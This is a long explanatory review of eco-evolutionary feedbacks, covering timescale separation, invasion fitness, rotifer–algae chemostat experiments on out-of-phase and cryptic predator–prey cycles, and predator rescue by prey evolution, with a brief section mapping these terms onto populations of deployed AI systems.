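# Eco-evolutionary feedbacks when ecology and evolution run at the same speed

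## Why ecology and evolution are usually modelled at different speeds

Ecological dynamics are changes over time in population sizes and in the resources or conditions that populations depend on. Evolutionary dynamics are changes in the frequencies of heritable types within a population, or in the average of a heritable trait such as body size. Each can alter the other. When predators become common, prey that are hard to eat survive better and spread. The predators then find less to eat and their numbers fall, which changes what kind of prey does well. Biologists call this kind of loop an eco-evolutionary feedback.

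The idea of eco-evolutionary feedback predates the term. Govaert, Fronhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks*, trace it to Pimentel's 1961 work on host populations, in which a population's mix of genotypes changes its density, and the new density changes selection on the genotypes. Most models still treat one half of this loop as fixed, on the grounds that evolution is much slower than ecology.

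### Population growth and the predator–prey cycle

Both fields start from the per-capita growth rate, which is a population's growth rate divided by its size, or (1/N)(dN/dt), where N is the number of individuals and t is time. A population of 1,000 cells that is gaining 200 cells a day has a per-capita growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a population of 10 that is gaining 2 a day.

The classic predator–prey model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, gives each species one such rate:

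(1/N)(dN/dt) = r − aP  (prey)

(1/P)(dP/dt) = eaN − m  (predator)

Here N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey population grows at rate r without predators, and each predator lowers that rate by a. Predators turn the prey they eat into offspring with efficiency e, and they die at rate m.

Predators increase when there are more than m/(ea) prey and decrease when there are fewer, so they keep increasing after the prey peak, until the prey fall to that threshold. In a small, smooth cycle, the threshold is midway between the prey's peak and trough, and the prey take a quarter of the cycle to fall to it. The predators therefore peak a quarter of a cycle after the prey, and this fraction is called the phase lag. The period of a small cycle is 2π/√(rm). With r at 1 per day and m at 0.25 per day, a cycle lasts about 12.6 days and the predators peak about 3.1 days after the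 prey.

The values of r, a, e and m stay constant. But a depends on how easily a predator can catch and digest its prey, which depends on bodies and behaviour that evolve. Jones and Ellner (2018), in *Evolutionary tradeoff and equilibrium in an aquatic predator-prey system*, note that ecological models conventionally use constant parameters, and that an influential 1999 textbook did not list evolution among the factors influencing interactions between species. In their laboratory system, where microscopic animals called rotifers eat algae, the cycles did not show the quarter-cycle lag.

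### Selection, invasion and stable strategies

Evolution by selection requires variation that offspring inherit. Individuals also differ in ways they do not pass on, which biologists call plasticity. For example, the same seed grows into a taller plant in better soil. Both kinds of difference can affect a population's surroundings, so they are easy to confuse. In *Analysing eco-evolutionary dynamics*, De Meester, Brans and colleagues (2019) criticise several studies for never establishing how much of the measured trait difference was genetic.

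Suppose that a population contains several types that breed true. Type i has per-capita growth rate wᵢ, which is its fitness, and makes up a share xᵢ of the population. The average fitness W is the sum of every type's fitness weighted by its share. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(wᵢ − W)

This is the replicator equation. A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above the average, W, and shrinks when it is below. The total population grows at per-capita rate W. Ecological change therefore depends on average fitness, while evolutionary change depends on how much the types' fitnesses differ from that average.

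Ecological and evolutionary change can run at very different speeds in the same population. If two types grow at 0.5 and 0.3 per day, the faster one rises from a tenth of the population to half in 11 days. If their growth rates differ by only 0.002 per day, the same rise takes three years, and the population may boom and crash many times before its composition changes noticeably.

Fitness is rarely a constant, since it depends on how much food and how many enemies there are. Theorists often handle this by asking whether a new type could get started at all. Let a resident type x settle to equilibrium, and write E(x) for the levels of food, predators and competitors that then prevail. The invasion fitness of a newcomer y is

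s(y | x) = the per-capita growth rate of y, while rare, in the environment E(x)

A rare newcomer is too scarce to change E(x). It can spread if s is positive and dies out if s is negative. The resident's own value, s(x | x), is zero, because a population at equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade:

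s(y | x*) < 0 for every alternative y ≠ x*

For a trait that varies continuously, one can use calculus to look for candidate values x*. The slope ∂s/∂y must be zero at y = x = x*, and if the second derivative ∂²s/∂y² is negative there, no slightly different type can invade.

Jones and Ellner apply the test to algae in a chemostat, a culture vessel with a constant inflow of nutrients and outflow of medium and organisms. Each algal clone, a group of genetically identical cells descended from one cell, has a food value p, between 0 and 1, for the rotifers that eat it. A rare clone's invasion fitness is its growth on the nutrient that the resident leaves over, minus its losses to rotifers and to the outflow. A lower p defends the clone against rotifers but makes it worse at taking up scarce nutrient. The net benefit of this defence depends on the number of rotifers, which depends on which clone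 is resident. Sometimes no single clone can keep out all the others, and the stable outcome is a combination of clones.

### Separating the timescales

Put the two processes side by side, with N for population size and z for the average trait:

dN/dt = F(N, z)

dz/dt = εG(N, z)

F and G stand for whatever rules govern the population and the trait. The speed ratio ε sets how fast traits change relative to population sizes, and is near zero when evolution is slow. Timescale separation is the assumption that one process finishes before the other has changed noticeably.

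Ecologists use the assumption to study N alone, setting ε to zero so that z stays constant. Evolutionary biologists use it to study z alone. They assume the population settles first, solve F(N, z) = 0 for the settled population size at each value of z, and put the result into the equation for z. For populations that never quite settle, *Antibiotic resistance in the wild* reviews the usual argument that short-term fluctuations average out and only the long-term average affects evolution. Many population-genetic models go further and hold population size constant. In adaptive dynamics, a family of models built on invasion fitness, mutations are so rare that the community always settles before the next one arrives.

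Separating the timescales gives the modeller two small problems in place of one larger one, and each can often be solved on paper. It also makes the ESS test available, because invasion fitness as defined above needs a settled resident. The feedback remains because, as Govaert and colleagues stress, a newcomer's invasion fitness still depends on conditions that the resident community has created.

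Separating the timescales rules out some dynamics, however. When each trait value has one settled population size that varies smoothly with the trait, the model reduces to a single equation for z. Its solutions can approach an equilibrium or move away from one, but they cannot cycle. The analysis therefore excludes any oscillation that arises because numbers and traits keep responding to each other. *Reversed predator–prey cycles are driven by the amplitude of prey oscillations* gives an example from a model in which predator and prey both evolve. Its predictions about when the usual order of the peaks reverses could not have come from a model with separate timescales.

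The speed ratio can also change over time. *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?* computes a version of it for a chemostat from the current state of the population. This version is the time the ecology needs to settle divided by the time evolution needs to shift the average rate of nutrient uptake, and it rises with the variance in uptake among the types present. A population that has just gained new variation may therefore violate the assumption that ecology is much faster than evolution until selection has used up that variation.

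### How fast evolution is

The conventional justification for modelling ecology and evolution at different speeds was a guess about orders of magnitude. In 1961, the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin put ecological time at tens of generations and evolutionary time at hundreds of thousands. On those figures, ε, the ratio of ecological to evolutionary time, is around one ten-thousandth, which is small enough to justify modelling the two separately.

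Evidence from living populations weighs against that division between fast ecology and slow evolution. Jones and Ellner cite guppies, small freshwater fish, whose life histories evolved within 4 to 11 years of a change in predation, at rates up to ten million times those inferred from fossils. Part of the difference comes from the length of time over which the rates are measured. Selection often changes direction, and as *How does genetic architecture affect eco-evolutionary dynamics?* points out, evolution can then be rapid over short periods while the responses cancel over long ones. A fossil series records the net change, but the predators and competitors alive at the time were affected by each short-term change.

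*How fast is fast?* (DeLong, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct comparison of how quickly traits and population sizes change. It covers 21 cases, from 15 studies, that tracked a trait and a population size over the same period, in organisms from algae and lizards to birds and humans. It expresses each change as a fraction of the starting value per generation. Traits changed on average about a quarter as fast as population size, and generally no more than two-thirds as fast. The trait changed more slowly in over 82% of individual time steps, though in rare steps it changed much faster. *Eco-evolution from deep time to contemporary dynamics* (Fronhofer, Corenblit and colleagues, 2022) summarises the gap as a factor of less than ten.

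A quarter is far more than one ten-thousandth, but the figure has limitations. It includes both plastic and genetic trait change, and the sample was too small to tell whether the two differ in speed. DeLong and colleagues also expect their sample to over-represent fast-evolving populations, because those are more likely to be studied. The trait changed nearly as fast as the population in only one case, the size of cell clumps in an alga, and clumps can keep growing after gene frequencies have stopped changing. The measured speed of evolution also depends on which trait is used. If an animal keeps its shape, a 2% gain in length is roughly a 6% gain in mass, so evolution appears about three times as fast when measured by mass.

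A trait that changes slowly can matter just as much as one that changes quickly. In the medium ground finch of the Galápagos, beaks changed more slowly than the number of birds, but even a small change in a beak can determine which seeds a bird can crack. DeLong and colleagues judge that the change in beaks was as vital to the species' persistence as the continuing swings in the island's productivity.

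The reasons traits usually change more slowly than population sizes are fairly well understood. The average value of a trait changes at a rate equal to its heritable variance times the slope of fitness against the trait. If little of the variation is heritable, or if fitness hardly depends on the trait, population size can change quickly while the trait barely changes. Traits can also change while population size stays constant, because some types can replace others even when the population's overall per-capita growth rate is zero.

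### What counts as an eco-evolutionary feedback

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to call it. Andrew Hendry's 2017 book distinguishes one-way influences, in which ecology changes evolution or evolution changes ecology, from feedbacks, in which each influences the other. *Let the concept of eco-evolutionary feedbacks be functional!* (Matthews 2018) quotes his narrow definition of feedback, which requires the two to influence each other "through the same traits and ecological variables". In the broad sense, the chain of influence can end at a different trait or ecological variable from the one where it began.

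De Meester and colleagues defend the broad sense. They argue that natural communities contain many species, and that most of the effects of evolution that ecologists would want to predict fall on species other than the one that evolved. A long chain of effects may also eventually lead back to the species that started it. In their hypothetical example, a lizard evolves in a warming climate, its prey community changes, and the vegetation thins as a result. The sparser cover then selects for a different body colour in the lizard. A researcher who followed only the first two steps would have missed this feedback.

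That is a good reason to study long chains, but a weaker reason to call all of them feedbacks. De Meester and colleagues would also count as a feedback a case in which climate change alters a predator's traits and the predator alters the prey community, with no effect back on the predator. Such a chain can badly harm a prey species, but it cannot produce a cycle or correct itself, and we need a theory of feedback to explain those behaviours.

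Bassar and colleagues drew the line elsewhere in 2021. As Fronhofer and colleagues report their view, the term should cover only feedbacks, broad or narrow, in which ecological and evolutionary change are not separated in time, because only then do dynamics emerge that classical models cannot explain. Fronhofer and colleagues accept the emphasis on matching speeds and object to a further assumption that they find in it, namely that both processes must be fast. They set out four extreme combinations, with a continuum between them:

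| | Fast ecology | Slow ecology |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast evolution** | Speeds match: rotifers and algae in a chemostat | Traits adapt quickly to an environment that changes slowly |
| **Slow evolution** | Traits stay nearly fixed while populations change, as classical ecology assumes | Speeds match: river plants and river channels over millions of years |

One example of ecology and evolution running at the same slow speed starts more than 400 million years ago, when plants began to spread from the coasts into river corridors. Flooding and shifting sediment selected for sturdier plants with deeper roots. The roots stabilised the banks, and rivers began to form muddy floodplains and winding channels, which had been rare or absent before. These landforms offered new habitats in which more plants evolved. Nobody can rerun this history without the roots, so the evidence for a closed feedback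 loop is weaker than in a laboratory culture. Even so, treating ecology and evolution as separate timescales is hard to justify whenever they run at similar speeds, whether both are fast or both are slow.

A system's position in the table can also change. Since traits usually change a little more slowly than populations, Fronhofer and colleagues expect that slowing the ecology will often bring the two to similar speeds. A stressor that lowers birth rates slows the ecology, although fewer births also mean fewer new mutations. Temperature affects both speeds. Population growth is fastest at an intermediate temperature, while mutation rates rise towards both extremes, so the speeds should match at some temperature on either side of the optimum. From this they predict that extreme warming will make eco-evolutionary feedbacks more common, but they do not test the prediction.

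### The same terms for AI systems

AI systems do not breed, so the biological terms need to be redefined for them. An AI population is a set of models or agents that are in use at the same time and draw on the same users, tasks or computing capacity. Its size is the number of running copies. A lineage is a line of models or agents that inherit weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), data or configuration from one another. Release means putting a new model version into use, and retirement means withdrawing an old one. Deployment adaptation is change in a system's behaviour while it is in use, through its context (the material it is currently working from), its stored memory or updates to its weights. A rise in the number of running copies is an ecological change, and a shift in the shares of different lineages is an evolutionary one. Deployment adaptation resembles plasticity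 if it disappears when a session ends, and is part of evolution if later models or agents inherit it.

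## How prey evolution changes predator–prey cycles

Much of the evidence that evolution can alter a population cycle comes from one laboratory system, in which rotifers eat single-celled green algae in a chemostat. Nitrogen limits algal growth, and the algae limit rotifer growth. Both organisms reproduce asexually in the vessel, so the algal population evolves when some clones outgrow others. The experimenter sets the nitrogen concentration of the inflow and the dilution rate, δ, the fraction of the vessel's contents that fresh medium replaces each day. A higher dilution rate brings in more nitrogen but washes out more organisms.

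### Cycles that were too slow

Fussmann, Ellner and colleagues (2000), in *Crossing the Hopf Bifurcation in a Live Predator-Prey System*, ran 18 of these cultures for 16 to 120 days. They counted both species daily and compared the results with a model in which all the algae were alike. (A Hopf bifurcation is the point at which a steady state gives way to a cycle.)

The model predicted well which cultures would cycle. With 80 micromoles of nitrogen per litre in the inflow, the populations held steady at low and high dilution rates and cycled at intermediate ones. Cycling began at a dilution rate between 0.32 and 0.64 per day and stopped at about 1.16 per day. With 514 micromoles per litre, the rotifers grazed the algae down to very low densities and then died out in all four cultures.

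The model got the timing wrong in two ways: the real cycles lasted longer than predicted, and the rotifers were scarcest at almost the same time as the algae were most abundant. Jones and Ellner describe long stretches in which algae were plentiful but rotifers stayed rare. The rotifers then multiplied rapidly while the density of algae hardly changed. This is hard to explain if all algal cells are alike, because the same amount of the same food should not keep rotifers rare at one time and let them multiply at another.

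Shertzer, Ellner and colleagues (2002), in *Predator-Prey Cycles in an Aquatic Microcosm*, turned four possible explanations into four versions of the model:

- Rotifers lay more viable eggs when food is plentiful.
- Algae are more nutritious when nitrogen is plentiful.
- Toxins build up in the vessel and alter the physiology of the algae.
- The algae evolve in response to being eaten.

Only the version with evolving algae was compatible with the chemostat data. The timing of the real cycles suggests why the other versions fit poorly. Egg viability cannot explain why rotifers stayed rare amid plentiful algae, since that is when their eggs should have been most viable. Low nitrogen could explain their rarity, because dense algae use up nitrogen and could become poor food, but it does not explain why the rotifers recovered while the density of algae, and so presumably the remaining nitrogen,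 had barely changed. Toxins released by rotifers would wash out too soon to explain cycles that lasted for weeks. At a dilution rate of 0.69 per day, the concentration of a dissolved substance halves each day once its source is gone.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the algae include undefended and defended clones. The defended clones' cells often pass through a rotifer's gut alive, but they take up nitrogen less well when it is scarce.

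When rotifers are numerous, they digest the undefended cells, so defended clones make up a growing share of the algae. The remaining algae are scarce and poor food, so the rotifers begin to decline.

With fewer rotifers, the algae recover. Most of the recovering cells are defended, however, so the rotifers keep declining even as algae become abundant. This is why rotifer numbers reach their low point so close to the algal peak.

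By then the dense algae have used up most of the nitrogen. Defence brings little benefit because few rotifers remain, and it slows growth most when nitrogen is scarce, so undefended clones outgrow the defended ones and replace them. The nitrogen supply limits the total amount of algae, which stays about the same while its quality as food improves. Once enough of the algae are digestible, the rotifers multiply and graze them down, and the cycle starts again.

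In the Lotka–Volterra model, predators recover as soon as there are enough prey. When the prey evolve, predators recover only after the mix of prey types has also changed. This delay lengthens the cycle and moves the predators' peak from a quarter of a cycle to about half a cycle after the prey's peak.

### A model with many clones

Jones and Ellner give a version of the model with any number of algal clones. Write S for the concentration of nitrogen in the vessel, S₀ for its concentration in the inflow, and Cᵢ for the density of clone i. R is the density of rotifers that can still breed, and B is the density of all rotifers. Each clone's food value, pᵢ, is the probability that a rotifer digests a cell it has swallowed. Adding up every clone's density multiplied by its food value gives Q = ΣpᵢCᵢ, the density of usable food. Then

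dS/dt = δ(S₀ − S) − ΣuᵢCᵢ  (nitrogen)

(1/Cᵢ)(dCᵢ/dt) = χ₁uᵢ − pᵢGB/(H + Q) − δ  (each clone)

dR/dt = [χ₂GQ/(H + Q) − δ − m − λ]R  (breeding rotifers)

dB/dt = χ₂GQR/(H + Q) − (δ + m)B  (all rotifers)

A clone grows by taking up nitrogen at rate uᵢ per cell and loses cells to rotifers and the outflow. The parameters G and H determine how fast rotifers feed, and χ₁ and χ₂ are the conversion factors from food to new cells and new rotifers, respectively. Rotifers die at rate m. They become too old to breed at rate λ but continue to eat.

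The cost of defence enters through the uptake of nitrogen:

uᵢ = ρS/(K(pᵢ) + S), where K(p) = K₀ + α₂(1 − p)^α₁

Here ρ is the maximum uptake rate, and K is the half-saturation constant, the nitrogen concentration at which a clone takes up nitrogen at half that rate. A clone with a high K therefore does badly when nitrogen is scarce. A fully digestible clone has the lowest K, K₀. The parameter α₂ sets how much defence raises K, and α₁ sets the shape of the trade-off curve.

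In one of the curves that Jones and Ellner fitted, K₀ is 4.3 micromoles per litre, α₁ is 1.35 and α₂ is 9.6. This gives a fully digestible clone a K of 4.3 and a well-defended clone, with a food value of 0.1, a K of about 12.6. At 1 micromole of nitrogen per litre, the digestible clone takes up nitrogen 2.6 times as fast as the defended one, but at 50 micromoles per litre it is only about 15% faster. The defended clone always loses cells to rotifers at a tenth of the digestible clone's rate, but this advantage matters only when there are many rotifers.

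In the model, rotifers can starve in a vessel full of algae because their growth depends on Q, not on the number of cells. The number of breeding rotifers stays constant when their birth rate, χ₂GQ/(H + Q), equals their losses, δ + m + λ. At a dilution rate of 0.69 per day, with m at 0.055 and λ at 0.4, losses are about 1.15 per day. Using Fussmann and colleagues' estimate of 2.25 per day for the maximum birth rate and Jones and Ellner's value for H, the rotifers need about 0.9 million fully digestible cells per millilitre to offset these losses, or nearly 9 million cells with a food value of 0.1. The inflow contains only enough nitrogen for about 4 million cells per millilitre, so rotifers fed entirely on the defended clone will decline however dense it becomes.

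Jones and Ellner measured most of the parameters or took them from earlier experiments, but they chose α₁ and α₂ to make the model's cycles match the observed ones in size, period and phase lag. The match therefore cannot confirm that the trade-off exists. It also does not establish the curve's shape, because a curve with α₁ at 0.78 fits about as well. The shape affects which clones survive. When α₁ is below 1, the survivors are more likely to be one very digestible clone and one very well-defended clone, whereas intermediate clones can persist when it is above 1.

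### Cultures with and without variation

If prey evolution causes the long cycles, they should disappear when the algae cannot evolve. Takehito Yoshida and colleagues tested this in 2003 by comparing chemostats in which all the algae came from a single clone with chemostats that contained many clones. With a single clone, the rotifers peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the algae, as in the classic model, but with many clones the two populations were nearly out of phase. Haruta, Yoshida and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges for Complex Microbial Ecosystems*, put the cycle period at about 7 to 10 days with a single clone and about 30 to 60 days with many.

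Yoshida's group also tested whether better-defended algae are worse competitors. They compared algae from cultures that rotifers had grazed with algae from cultures without rotifers. Jones and Ellner report that the grazed algae were smaller and competed less well, and that rotifers grew poorly on them. The differences persisted when later generations of both groups grew under the same conditions, which indicates that the algae had evolved and were not simply reacting to the rotifers around them.

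The prey-evolution hypothesis came from observations of long, out-of-phase cycles, so cultures with many clones could not test it independently. The single-clone cultures could, because the model predicted that they would have short cycles with a normal phase lag. A different result would have been strong evidence against prey evolution as the explanation.

The other weakness is that nobody tracked the clones. Yoshida's group showed that cycles change when the algae vary genetically, and that grazing produces defended algae. They inferred that defended and undefended clones replace each other in every cycle.

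### Following the clones

In 2006, Meyer and colleagues filled part of this gap with a method for measuring the shares of two particular clones from differences in their DNA. As Haruta and colleagues describe the result, the undefended clone gained while rotifers were scarce and algae abundant, and the defended clone gained when the rotifers increased and the algae declined. This is the reversal of selection that the hypothesis requires, but it happened only once. Afterwards, the rotifers stayed abundant and the defended clone took over completely.

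The same work supported the model's idea of food value. The rotifers swallowed both clones indiscriminately, but cells of the defended clone passed through the gut alive much more often.

Kasada's *Dynamic change of biological interactions and its consequences in ecological systems* describes a 2014 experiment that used the same method to examine the trade-off between defence and growth by comparing two pairs of clones. In one pair, the defended clone grew much more slowly than its partner and gained only modest protection. In the other, the defended clone was well protected and grew only slightly more slowly than its partner.

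The pair with the strong trade-off between defence and growth showed the same pattern in three replicate chemostats. The defended clone spread as the rotifers increased, but the undefended clone then returned and almost entirely replaced it, and the prey and rotifer populations stabilized. In Kasada's model, rotifers cannot survive on this pair's defended clone alone, so they persist only because selection removes that clone.

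With the pair of algal clones in which defense reduced growth only slightly, the clones coexisted in two chemostats, and the defended clone took over or nearly did so in the other two. In Kasada's model, this pair lies close to the boundary between coexistence and takeover, so a slight difference in dilution rate can change the outcome. In one of the chemostats where the clones coexisted, rotifer numbers followed the shares of the two clones more closely than the total amount of algae, so counting algal cells alone would have missed what was driving the rotifers.

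None of these chemostats went through a series of long cycles. This is not surprising, because their dilution rate was about 0.5 per day, within the range where Fussmann and colleagues had found that populations switch from steady to cycling. Kasada's model also predicts a steady state for both pairs, whether or not the algae can evolve. Tracking the clones therefore confirmed that selection reverses as rotifer numbers change, but did not show the reversal repeating over successive long cycles.

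### Variation, cost and kind of defence

The amount of heritable variation in the prey matters as well as its presence, because prey with less variation evolve more slowly in response to their predators. Becks, Ellner and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Reduction of adaptive genetic diversity radically alters eco-evolutionary community dynamics*, using the same species of rotifer and a different alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They found that reducing the variation changed the kind of dynamics that followed, not only their speed.

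The second alga also extends the explanation to another kind of defence. The defended cells in the earlier experiments survived being swallowed, but this alga's defended clones grow in clumps. Its cycles with the rotifer can still be out of phase in the same way.

The way defence slows the prey's growth can also affect the outcome. Ehrlich and Gaedke (2018), in *Not attackable or not crackable*, compared two possibilities in a chemostat model. A defended clone could have a higher half-saturation constant, as in Jones and Ellner's model, or a lower maximum growth rate, as in Kasada's. A higher half-saturation constant slows growth severely when nitrogen is scarce but only slightly when it is plentiful. After heavy grazing, few algae are left to use the nitrogen, so its concentration rises and the defended clone can grow quickly enough to avoid extinction. A lower maximum growth rate slows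 growth at every concentration. In the model, a higher half-saturation constant makes it easier for the two clones to coexist, but stabilises the populations less than a lower maximum growth rate does. This may also help explain why cycles appear so readily in Jones and Ellner's model and not in Kasada's.

Ehrlich and Gaedke also found that defences that waste the predator's time make coexistence more likely and cycles less likely in the model. When prey fight off an attack, undefended prey benefit because the predator has less time to eat them. Camouflage doesn't have this effect because it takes up none of the predator's time.

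Algae that survive being swallowed should waste even more of a rotifer's time, since the rotifer has to process each cell as if it were food. In Jones and Ellner's model, however, rotifers respond to hard-to-digest algae as they would to scarce food, by filtering water faster. They also tried a model in which the filtering rate did not depend on food value, and it fitted the cycles less well. How much a defended cell interferes with a rotifer's feeding can therefore help determine whether the populations cycle.

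### Prey evolution that rescues a predator

If selection against defended prey can keep rotifers alive in a benign chemostat, it might also save them when conditions worsen. Biologists call it indirect evolutionary rescue when a species that does not evolve escapes extinction because another species evolves. When higher mortality reduces predator numbers, defence becomes less useful to the prey. Undefended prey spread, the remaining predators eat better, and the predator population may recover.

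Hermann and Becks (2022), in *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction*, began with a model of one defended and one undefended prey clone. They ran each case twice, once letting the mix of prey change and once with the prey's traits fixed at their starting average. They counted a rescue only if the predators survived in the first run and died out in the second. Rescues occurred at intermediate levels of predator mortality, because predators often survived without prey evolution when mortality was low and died out even with it when mortality was very high. Starting with a larger share of defended prey made evolution necessary for predator survival at lower levels of mortality.

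They then tested the idea in flasks, using salt to kill rotifers at concentrations that did not noticeably affect algal growth. They used three salt concentrations and seven starting mixes of the two clones, ranging from 0% to 100% defended algae, with ten flasks for each combination. The experiment lasted eight days, or about four rotifer generations, which they judged too few for the rotifers to evolve salt tolerance.

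At 4 millimoles of salt per litre, the rotifers died out in only one of the 70 flasks. At 5.5 millimoles, they declined in every flask, and for each starting mix, fewer than half of the populations survived.

At a salt concentration of 5 millimoles, rotifer survival depended on the share of algae that were defended. When at least 90% of the algae were defended at the start, the rotifers declined in all 20 flasks and survived in only one. With fewer defended algae, most populations survived, although survival began to fall once the defended share reached half. In flasks that started with 70% defended algae, the average number of rotifers fell for several days, then rose again after the undefended clone had increased. Across the flasks at this salt concentration, rotifer populations grew faster in the second half of the experiment where undefended algae had increased more in the first half.

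This fits the proposed mechanism well, but the experiment could not repeat the model's most useful comparison. An experimenter can grow a single clone but cannot easily keep two clones in a flask at fixed frequencies. Some rotifers probably survived because there were enough undefended algae from the start. The undefended clone also grows faster, so the rotifers may have benefited from more food as well as better food, and Hermann and Becks did not separate the two effects. They also counted a population as extinct below one rotifer per millilitre, when a flask could still contain about 20 animals.

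Where rescue failed at high starting shares of defended algae, the undefended clone still had the advantage, but it started from so few cells that the rotifers died out before it became common. Rescue therefore depends on how quickly the prey's composition can change compared with how quickly the predators are dying. Hermann and Becks expect rescue to be less likely when defence reduces prey growth only slightly, because undefended prey then gain on defended prey more slowly.

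### What out-of-phase cycles can prove

Researchers who studied predator–prey cycles in the past recorded when each population peaked, but few recorded which types of prey were present. In *A newly discovered role of evolution in previously published consumer-resource dynamics*, Hiltunen, Hairston and colleagues (2014) used the timing of the peaks to look for prey evolution in old data. They used strict criteria to select 21 two-species time series published between 1934 and 1997, and applied a statistical method designed to detect a change from classic cycles to longer, out-of-phase ones.

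About half of the studies showed evidence of the longer cycles. Hiltunen and colleagues conclude that rapid prey evolution is the most likely explanation. If they are right, evolution was affecting textbook examples of predator–prey dynamics that ecologists spent decades trying to explain by assuming traits were fixed.

An out-of-phase cycle rules out the simplest alternative, that the predators' growth rate depends only on the current number of prey and always rises with it. A population at its peak or trough is momentarily neither growing nor shrinking. In a perfectly out-of-phase cycle, predators are at their trough when prey are most abundant and at their peak when prey are scarcest, so their growth rate is zero at both the highest and the lowest supply of food. This contradicts the assumption that predators always grow faster when there are more prey, so something other than the current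 number of prey must be affecting them.

A long delay between eating and reproducing could shift the peaks in the same way as evolution. This is implausible for the rotifers, because the extra delay would have to be about ten days in a 40-day cycle, and a rotifer generation takes two days or less. It is more plausible for animals that develop slowly. Prey can also become harder to eat through plasticity, without evolving. The theory that Kasada reviews suggests that plastic defences tend to stabilise populations more than evolving ones do, so persistent cycles are some evidence for evolution. But researchers cannot tell from a time series of the two population sizes whether a defence was inherited.

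The rotifer experiments are convincing because researchers ruled out specific alternative explanations, measured a heritable trade-off, and removed the variation to see whether the long cycles would disappear. The older time series lack this kind of evidence, so Hiltunen and colleagues' reanalysis is best read as a reason to run similar experiments on other species.

Prey can be evolving even when the phase lag is normal. In Kasada's chemostats, the shares of the clones changed greatly without producing long cycles. Evolution can also leave other traces in the population counts. Van Velzen (2022), in *Quantifying the capacity for contemporary trait changes to drive intermittent*, lists cycles in which the predators peak before their prey, and cycles in which the predators fluctuate widely while the prey total stays nearly constant.

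Some cultures switch between the two patterns even under constant conditions. Bengfort, Velzen and Gaedke (2017) discuss chemostats in which regular quarter-lag cycles gave way at times to out-of-phase ones. Neither the classic models nor models in which only the prey evolve predict this. Such switches make short records especially hard to interpret, and Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, note that field observations of predator–prey cycles cover only a few periods. Two ecologists who sampled the same population in different years could find different phase lags and reach opposite conclusions about whether its prey were evolving.

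## How changes in type can hide a population cycle

When rotifers eat a mixture of algal clones, both populations usually rise and fall, about half a cycle apart. But if defended clones grow almost as well as vulnerable ones, the total number of algae can stay almost level while rotifer numbers keep swinging. Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, called this pattern cryptic because counts of the two species don't show that one is eating the other. The proportions of vulnerable and defended algae still cycle.

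### How the prey total stays level

Suppose a millilitre of culture contains 600,000 vulnerable algae, which rotifers always digest, and 400,000 defended algae, which they digest one time in ten. Rotifers become common and eat 200,000 vulnerable cells. Those cells no longer take up nitrogen, so the defended algae can use it to add about 200,000 cells.

The total is still a million, but the food has become worse. Multiplying each type's density by its food value gives 640,000 cells' worth of usable food before the change and 460,000 after. The rotifers go hungry, and their numbers fall. The vulnerable algae then grow slightly faster than the defended ones and displace them, until the food is good enough for the rotifers to multiply again.

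When one type's losses and the other's gains nearly cancel in the total, ecologists call it density compensation. It works only if defence barely impairs the algae in other ways. If the defended algae were much worse at taking up nitrogen, the same supply would support fewer of them, and the total would dip whenever they were in the majority.

### A model with two types of prey

Yoshida and colleagues' model has one predator and two types of prey. Write N₁ for the density of the defended type, N₂ for the density of the vulnerable type, N for their sum and P for the density of predators. As in the many-clone model, pᵢ is a type's food value and Q, now p₁N₁ + p₂N₂, is the density of usable food. Then

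(1/Nᵢ)(dNᵢ/dt) = f(N, P, θᵢ) − pᵢPg(Q)  (each prey type)

(1/P)(dP/dt) = Qg(Q) − m  (predator)

The function f is a prey type's growth rate before losses to predators. It falls as N rises, because both types compete for the same resources, and it increases with θᵢ, a birth-rate parameter that is slightly higher for the vulnerable type. The function g sets how intensively each predator feeds, and m is the predators' death rate. The model does not specify the exact forms of f and g, so its results apply to a family of predator–prey models that includes the rotifer chemostat.

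Subtracting the defended type's equation from the vulnerable type's shows how the mix changes:

(d/dt) ln(N₂/N₁) = c − (p₂ − p₁)Pg(Q)

Here c is the growth lost to defence, measured as the difference between the two types' values of f. The vulnerable type's share of the population grows when c is greater than that type's extra losses to predators.

At equilibrium the two terms are equal, so the density of predators is

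P* = c/[(p₂ − p₁)g(Q*)]

Predator births match deaths at only one level of usable food, so Q* does not depend on c, the reduction in growth caused by defence. P* is therefore proportional to c. If defence reduces growth by half as much, half as many predators are enough to cancel the vulnerable type's advantage.

A lower cost also slows the cycle. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a small cycle lasts 2π/√(rm), where r is the prey's growth rate without predators. In a cryptic cycle, the ratio N₂/N₁ takes the place of the prey, and its growth rate without predators is the cost, c. Jones and Ellner (2007) prove in *Effects of rapid prey evolution on predator-prey cycles* that the period is proportional to 1/√c when c is small. Cutting a small cost to a quarter therefore doubles the period, and the period grows without bound as the cost approaches zero.

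This slowing helps to explain why the prey total stays level. After a disturbance, crowding returns the total to its limit at a rate that hardly depends on the cost of defence, so when the cycle is slow enough, the total has time to recover at every stage. Relative to the swings in the prey mix, cutting the cost to a quarter halves the swings in the prey total and doubles those in predator numbers, with each measured as a fraction of its equilibrium value.

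Jones and Ellner also derive the timing of the peaks. In the limit where defence carries almost no disadvantage, the two prey types cycle exactly half a cycle apart, and the predators are also half a cycle apart from the total prey population. The predators peak a quarter of a cycle after the vulnerable type, as they would if it were the only prey, so a researcher who counted the predators and only the vulnerable prey would see an ordinary predator–prey cycle.

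The proof replaces the model's curves with straight lines around the equilibrium, so it is reliable only for small cycles. It guarantees cryptic cycles only where defence has almost no drawback and the equilibrium has just become unstable.

Yoshida and colleagues extended the result by simulating the chemostat model with parameters estimated for the rotifers and algae. They gave the defended clone a half-saturation constant for nitrogen 5% higher than the vulnerable clone's, and set its defence well above the level at which cycling begins. Predator density varied nearly twofold, the average food value of the algae varied moderately, and total algal density barely changed.

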